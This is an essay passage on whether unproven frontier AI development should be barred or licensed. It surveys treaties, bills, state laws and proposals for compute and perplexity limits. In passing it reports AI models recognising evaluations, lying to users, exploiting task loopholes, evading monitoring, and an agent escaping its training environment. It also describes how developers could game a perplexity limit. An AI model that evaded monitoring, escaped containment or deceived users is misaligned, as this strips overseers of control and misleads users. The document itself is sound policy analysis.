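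Small trials are valuable only if the danger grows with the size of the experiment. A trial with 30 volunteers carries a hundredth of the risk of one with 3,000. But even a single mirror bacterium would multiply if it could grow and divide outside the laboratory, so researchers cannot test its effect on an ecosystem with a small release. Whether small systems are a good guide to larger ones is also an important question in AI research.

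Consent lets people accept risks that a regulator could not fairly impose on them, but it is useful only when no one else bears the risk. A virologist can agree to work with a dangerous flu virus but cannot consent for everyone else who might catch it. Governments sometimes decide for the public, as the AEC did in Detroit. Its decision would have been easier to defend if it had published its advisers' doubts and given local people a hearing before issuing the permit. In 1957, Congress required a more open licensing process.

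A ban on dangerous research prevents less learning when safety can be studied indirectly. Immunologists can learn something about the danger of mirror bacteria without creating any, by exposing human cells to mirror proteins to see whether they react. Such evidence is incomplete. The drug TGN1412, for example, seemed safe in monkeys but made human volunteers critically ill. But when a failure could be permanent and worldwide, it is better to base the next decision on incomplete evidence from a safe experiment than to run a dangerous one.

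Fermi 1 does not fit the pattern well. The people at risk had not consented, the containment was uncertain and the advisers wanted more experience with smaller reactors, yet the AEC let construction begin. The most likely explanation is that the government wanted the reactor. The AEC was both promoting nuclear power and judging its safety, and Vance openly weighed the doubts against the harm a delay would do to the programme. The four questions are therefore a better guide to the decisions of a careful regulator than to those of an enthusiastic one.

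The hardest case would be research that has large benefits but fails on all four questions, because society could learn whether it was safe only by taking the risk. Research on mirror bacteria is not quite such a case, because most of the expected medical benefits come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell.

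## Whether AI development that cannot be shown to be safe should be barred

Giving up mirror bacteria would be a small loss, because hardly anyone wants them. Many people want more capable AI, but nobody can yet show that the most capable systems will stay under human control. METR, for example, thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because of what the models could not yet do.

A legislature that wants to bar unproven AI systems has to decide whether to stop companies from training them, using them internally, or releasing them to the public. People who argue about banning AI often have different stages in mind, and a good argument for controlling releases may not justify stopping research.

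### The case for a bar

In written testimony published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the central problem as how people can keep power, forever, over systems more powerful than themselves. In a separate statement to senators, he said developers should have to demonstrate safety to regulators. In a later Guardian article, summarised by the news site AInauten, he called for licences and minimum standards both before companies build frontier systems and before they release them.

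Companies argue that the law should not set a numerical limit on risk because they do not know how to meet any such limit. Russell answers that nobody would accept this argument from the operator of a nuclear power station. He would vary the limit with the severity of the harm. People might tolerate a system that impersonates a human once a month, but he suggests that the chance of human extinction should perhaps be below one in 100 million per year.

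Russell is right that ignorance is a poor excuse. The rule does not require the impossible, because a developer can comply by not building the system. But the argument applies only to systems that might plausibly cause a catastrophe. A model that sorts holiday photographs, for example, does not need a licence just because nobody fully understands it. Somebody therefore has to decide which systems pose that risk.

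The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, applies to a much narrower class of AI. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing it, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter.

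The condition about public support does not depend on whether the technology works. Scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe and the public could still refuse it, perhaps because of its effect on jobs. A developer cannot meet either condition on its own, much as no electricity company could satisfy California's condition on nuclear waste. The Statement is too short to explain who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

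### A draft treaty that limits research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing models could stay in use.

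These limits are so strict that a company could not lawfully train another model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025 and by their estimate took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. They chose low limits because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to produce a dangerous system, and they think a limit set too high would be far worse than one set too low.

The treaty would also restrict some research on algorithms. The authors admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. Their reason is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If t is the number of years before a run of 10^22 operations can do what one of 10^24 does now, then:

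3^t = 100, so t ≈ 4.2 years

The treaty lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations. After four years of unrestricted progress in algorithms, the same chips could get the same result in about a week. A limit on computing power would therefore soon stop working unless governments lowered it every year, and they might eventually have to monitor home computers.

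Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal has other drawbacks, including lost benefits and powers that governments could abuse. They argue that superintelligence in the hands of one company would concentrate power more dangerously. Their proposal is severe, but it follows fairly directly from their premises that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable and that nobody knows how to lower it in time. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 has much less reason to accept the proposal.

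### A bill for a permanent ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would go further by permanently prohibiting superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison.

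A permanent ban does not require safety, because no evidence of safety would ever lift it. The pause is conditional on the government writing the rules, so officials could extend it indefinitely by failing to write them.

The definition is also very broad. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, write in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the ban covers any system that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models arguably meet that description. A bill that carries prison sentences needs a clearer definition, for the reasons Fuller gave about laws people cannot follow. Cappelletti thought the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress.

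### The case for permission with duties

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's upper limit. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

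New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to prove that a model is safe or to obtain a licence. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has probably complied.

The coalition behind the ARI letter thinks transparency will keep falling short without binding standards. Supporters of the state laws can reply that incident reports are the kind of evidence a later standard would need. Nobody can write a good test for failures that companies keep secret, and aviation regulators learned much of what they know from fault reports.

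The broader case for permission is that developers learn about safety from real systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents advanced AI as a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers able to learn from each one about the next. On this view, releasing models gradually means taking small steps, like a drug trial that starts with 30 volunteers. But OpenAI also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A new model that differs sharply from the last may be a larger step than developers expected.

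Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed, so they should ask how to build AI as well as whether to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five things Amodei wants in federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators placed inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to pace development generally.

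Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. The criticism is fair, because good practice can prevent a misconfigured test or a stolen password but cannot supply a method that nobody has found. Still, Amodei's proposals go well beyond SB 53, and several of them are duties that companies could perform now.

### Objections to licensing

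Critics of licensing say it protects large companies from competition. Suppose an application requires $20 million of testing and legal work. That cost would be 0.04% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half of annual revenue for a start-up that takes in $40 million. Legislators can exempt smaller developers, as California did, but the exemption becomes risky if small developers can also build dangerous models.

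Large companies may also try to weaken the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. A licence that is easy to keep could give the public false confidence while still deterring newcomers.

Another objection is that regulators have no reliable tests, so a licensing office might refuse everyone or approve whoever wrote the most impressive application. This is a strong reason not to require a licence for ordinary products. It is a weaker reason for systems that might cause a permanent catastrophe, because supporters of a bar would accept the office refusing everyone until better tests existed. In that case, they should openly defend the licence requirement as a ban.

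R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) argues that the bill would give the government unprecedented power over speech as well as technology. American courts are suspicious of any rule that requires official permission to speak, and the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But the federal judge hearing the Setzer case said in May 2025 that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

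The free-speech objection probably matters most for limits on research. A scientist who publishes a better algorithm is plainly communicating, whereas running thousands of chips for months looks more like operating a factory. An American court would therefore be most likely to question the draft treaty's research limits, which stop people from getting round its computing limits.

### From certifying safety to taking care

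California's legislature came closer to demanding proof of safety in SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The original bill required developers to consider, before training a very large model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, with a margin for error. Developers had to certify their determinations under penalty of perjury.

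The original bill was less absolute than its critics sometimes suggested. A developer that could not certify a model as safe could still train it, but had to take extra precautions, such as being able to shut the model down completely. Developers that did certify safety were exempt from those duties.

Legislators then weakened the bill in stages. A later version required "reasonable assurance" against severe harm, but explicitly not certainty. In August 2024 they replaced that with "reasonable care", removed the perjury penalty and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The final bill still forbade companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths.

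Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give people a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators agreed to drop that rule.

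The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company sells a system or puts it into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The preamble suggests that a model may also fall outside the rules if a company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used an unreleased model to speed up its own research might rely on this. Some duties apply earlier, however. For example, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 operations in training, which may be well before release.

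### Three proposals in Congress

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. By December there were three more detailed proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

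| Proposal | Approval and standards | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release | Government evaluators inside the companies |

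FRONTIER and MONITOR differ mainly in what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. The developer may release it under FRONTIER unless the government blocks the release, but must wait for approval under MONITOR.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of development. A government centre could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. Most of this would take 18 months to come into force, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately.

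### Whether research is harmless until release

Exempting everything before release makes sense if a product can hurt people only once they have it. This is true of most software, but events in 2026 showed that it is not reliably true of frontier AI. Models from several companies reached real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be contained. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after an AI agent escaped its training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

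The incidents did limited damage, and better containment would probably have prevented many of them, so they do not show that all AI research is too dangerous to allow. But a model can affect outsiders before anyone sells it, as the incidents did show, so research is not always harmless before release.

An unreleased model can also cause harm without escaping. A company could use it to build a more capable successor faster than people can check the work, or thieves could steal it. Amodei announced in his essay that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting it.

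The law could treat AI research more like a test flight. The FAA lets people fly unproven aircraft but decides where. A similar permit for AI could require a developer to keep a powerful model off the internet, record what it does and prove that staff can stop it quickly. Companies can already do these things, although a sufficiently capable model might find a way around these controls. Such a permit would be better than a complete exemption and much easier to justify than a ban on all research.

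### Whether safety research needs stronger models

If researchers can learn to make advanced AI safe only by building it, a bar on development would stop them from learning how to show that it is safe. Some evidence supports the premise. Models that recognise when they are being tested have become a serious problem for evaluators, and researchers could not have studied this problem properly in earlier systems that lacked the ability. Future models may develop other troublesome behaviours that researchers cannot study today.

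But researchers still have much to learn from existing models. Scher and colleagues point out that people can still trick frontier models into giving forbidden answers, and that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to stop them. Researchers could continue to study these problems during a pause. A pause would also keep models within the limits that METR's reassuring judgement mostly depended on.

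Scher and colleagues doubt that AI will do much of the safety research itself, as some developers hope. A weak model may not solve the problem, while a model strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. Models between these two could be useful, particularly if people can check answers more easily than they can find them. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but nobody has a comparable way to check a claim that a new training method makes a model honest.

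A bar would therefore probably do little harm to safety research in its first few years, but more later as researchers ran out of questions they could answer using existing models. Supporters of a decades-long halt need a plan for that later period, such as a single, closely monitored project. Scher and colleagues include such a project among their possible conditions for ending the halt.

### Whether a bar would hold across firms and countries

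If only cautious developers stop, the others catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company reached the same point. An American law could still prevent accidents in American laboratories, but it could not stop a foreign developer from building a similar system. If that developer were less careful, the world might be no safer.

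A treaty restricting AI development would be easier to enforce than a ban on an idea, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, and large data centres use a lot of electricity. Under the draft treaty, governments would find existing chips, track new ones and inspect how people use them. They would check compliance with the research limits partly through interviews and whistleblowers, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

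This might work against large secret projects for a while, but it seems less likely to work over several decades, because one unexpected discovery could sharply reduce the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the required computing about sevenfold. They acknowledge that the treaty might fail and that governments do not yet want it.

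A country has reasons to act at home even though a worldwide bar is difficult to achieve. If it wants others to accept inspections, it will have to accept them itself, and domestic rules on reporting and containment are useful even if no treaty follows. But the difficulty is a reason to be cautious about a long national ban without a worldwide one.

### Limits that a developer can measure

A prohibition that ends when AI is "safe" needs a way to recognise safety. A numerical standard like Russell's would be clear, but by the rule of three, showing a risk below one in 100 million per year would take about 300 million years of observation without a disaster. So a developer could meet it only by explaining convincingly why the system cannot fail. Scher and colleagues suggest looking instead for a years-long record of solving alignment problems and for agreement among researchers about which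 methods work. These are sensible signs of progress, but people could disagree for years about whether they had appeared.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that developers could measure more directly. When a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

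loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, where a lower figure means better prediction. If this is a natural logarithm, the perplexity is about 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit before reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

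Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and they want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safeguards improved. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

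Comparing companies' models by loss per token can mislead, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second wrongly looks better. Davidmanheim says this is a real problem, because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Regulators could largely fix it by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead.

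Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and does not capture what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for completing tasks.

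*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), gives some of Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

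Developers could cheat as well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model could presumably work well without using the letter "Z". A model trained this way would score poorly on ordinary text without being much weaker. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none, and harder to cheat than a promise to write a good safety case.

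Epoch AI makes a related criticism of limits on computing power. When the EU drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training used 90% to 99% of the total computing power, so the amount used in that stage was a fair guide to a model's ability. Later stages now contribute much more. Any single measure will probably become outdated, so a law should let a regulator revise it.

Measurable limits have a great advantage over a demand for proof because a developer can obey them now, by stopping, and can know in advance roughly where to stop. The difficult judgement is then what evidence should let a developer continue. If the rules were vague about this, companies would negotiate each limit as they approached it, much as carmakers did with their deadlines.

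Amodei's speed limit avoids part of this problem because it requires only a delay, which any company can comply with. Under the proposed law, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic's own voluntary wait is only 14 days. The delay gives evaluators time to look for problems, but it does not give them the ability to find those problems, and it ends whether or not they have found them.

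### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

An agreement among developers could also break competition law. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

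American courts have been unsympathetic to competitors who restrict competition for the sake of safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not allow the defense that competition itself was harmful. Courts might also reject that defense if AI developers agreed to release weaker models.

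The subscribers still have to prove there was an agreement. Several executives can reach the same opinion independently, and the law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. Each developer could also adopt a limit on its own, but it would worry that the others might not. Legislation would solve both problems, because companies do not conspire by obeying the same statute, and a rival that broke it would face a penalty.

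### What delay costs

The R Street Institute cites a projection that companies will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, and warns that the Sanders-Casar bill would greatly damage growth and innovation. A long halt would certainly cost investors money. The size of the investment also suggests that a bar will become harder to impose each year. Justice Douglas had a similar fear about the Fermi 1 reactor when the government let a company build it before its safety was settled.

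The more serious harm from delay is lost lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption, each year of delay would result in 30 million preventable deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average. A one-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced that chance by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

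On the same assumptions, a 20-year halt would lead to 600 million deaths. To make up for them, it would have to reduce the risk by about seven percentage points, which is most of the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues discuss. People who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent will accept a much longer delay. But those who expect a less careful developer to take over during the halt may not accept even a short one, because the delay could then increase the risk.

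The draft treaty would keep existing models in use and allow specialised AI for purposes such as medicine, so the loss would be smaller than calculated here. How much smaller depends on how many of the hoped-for treatments need a more capable general system, which nobody knows yet.
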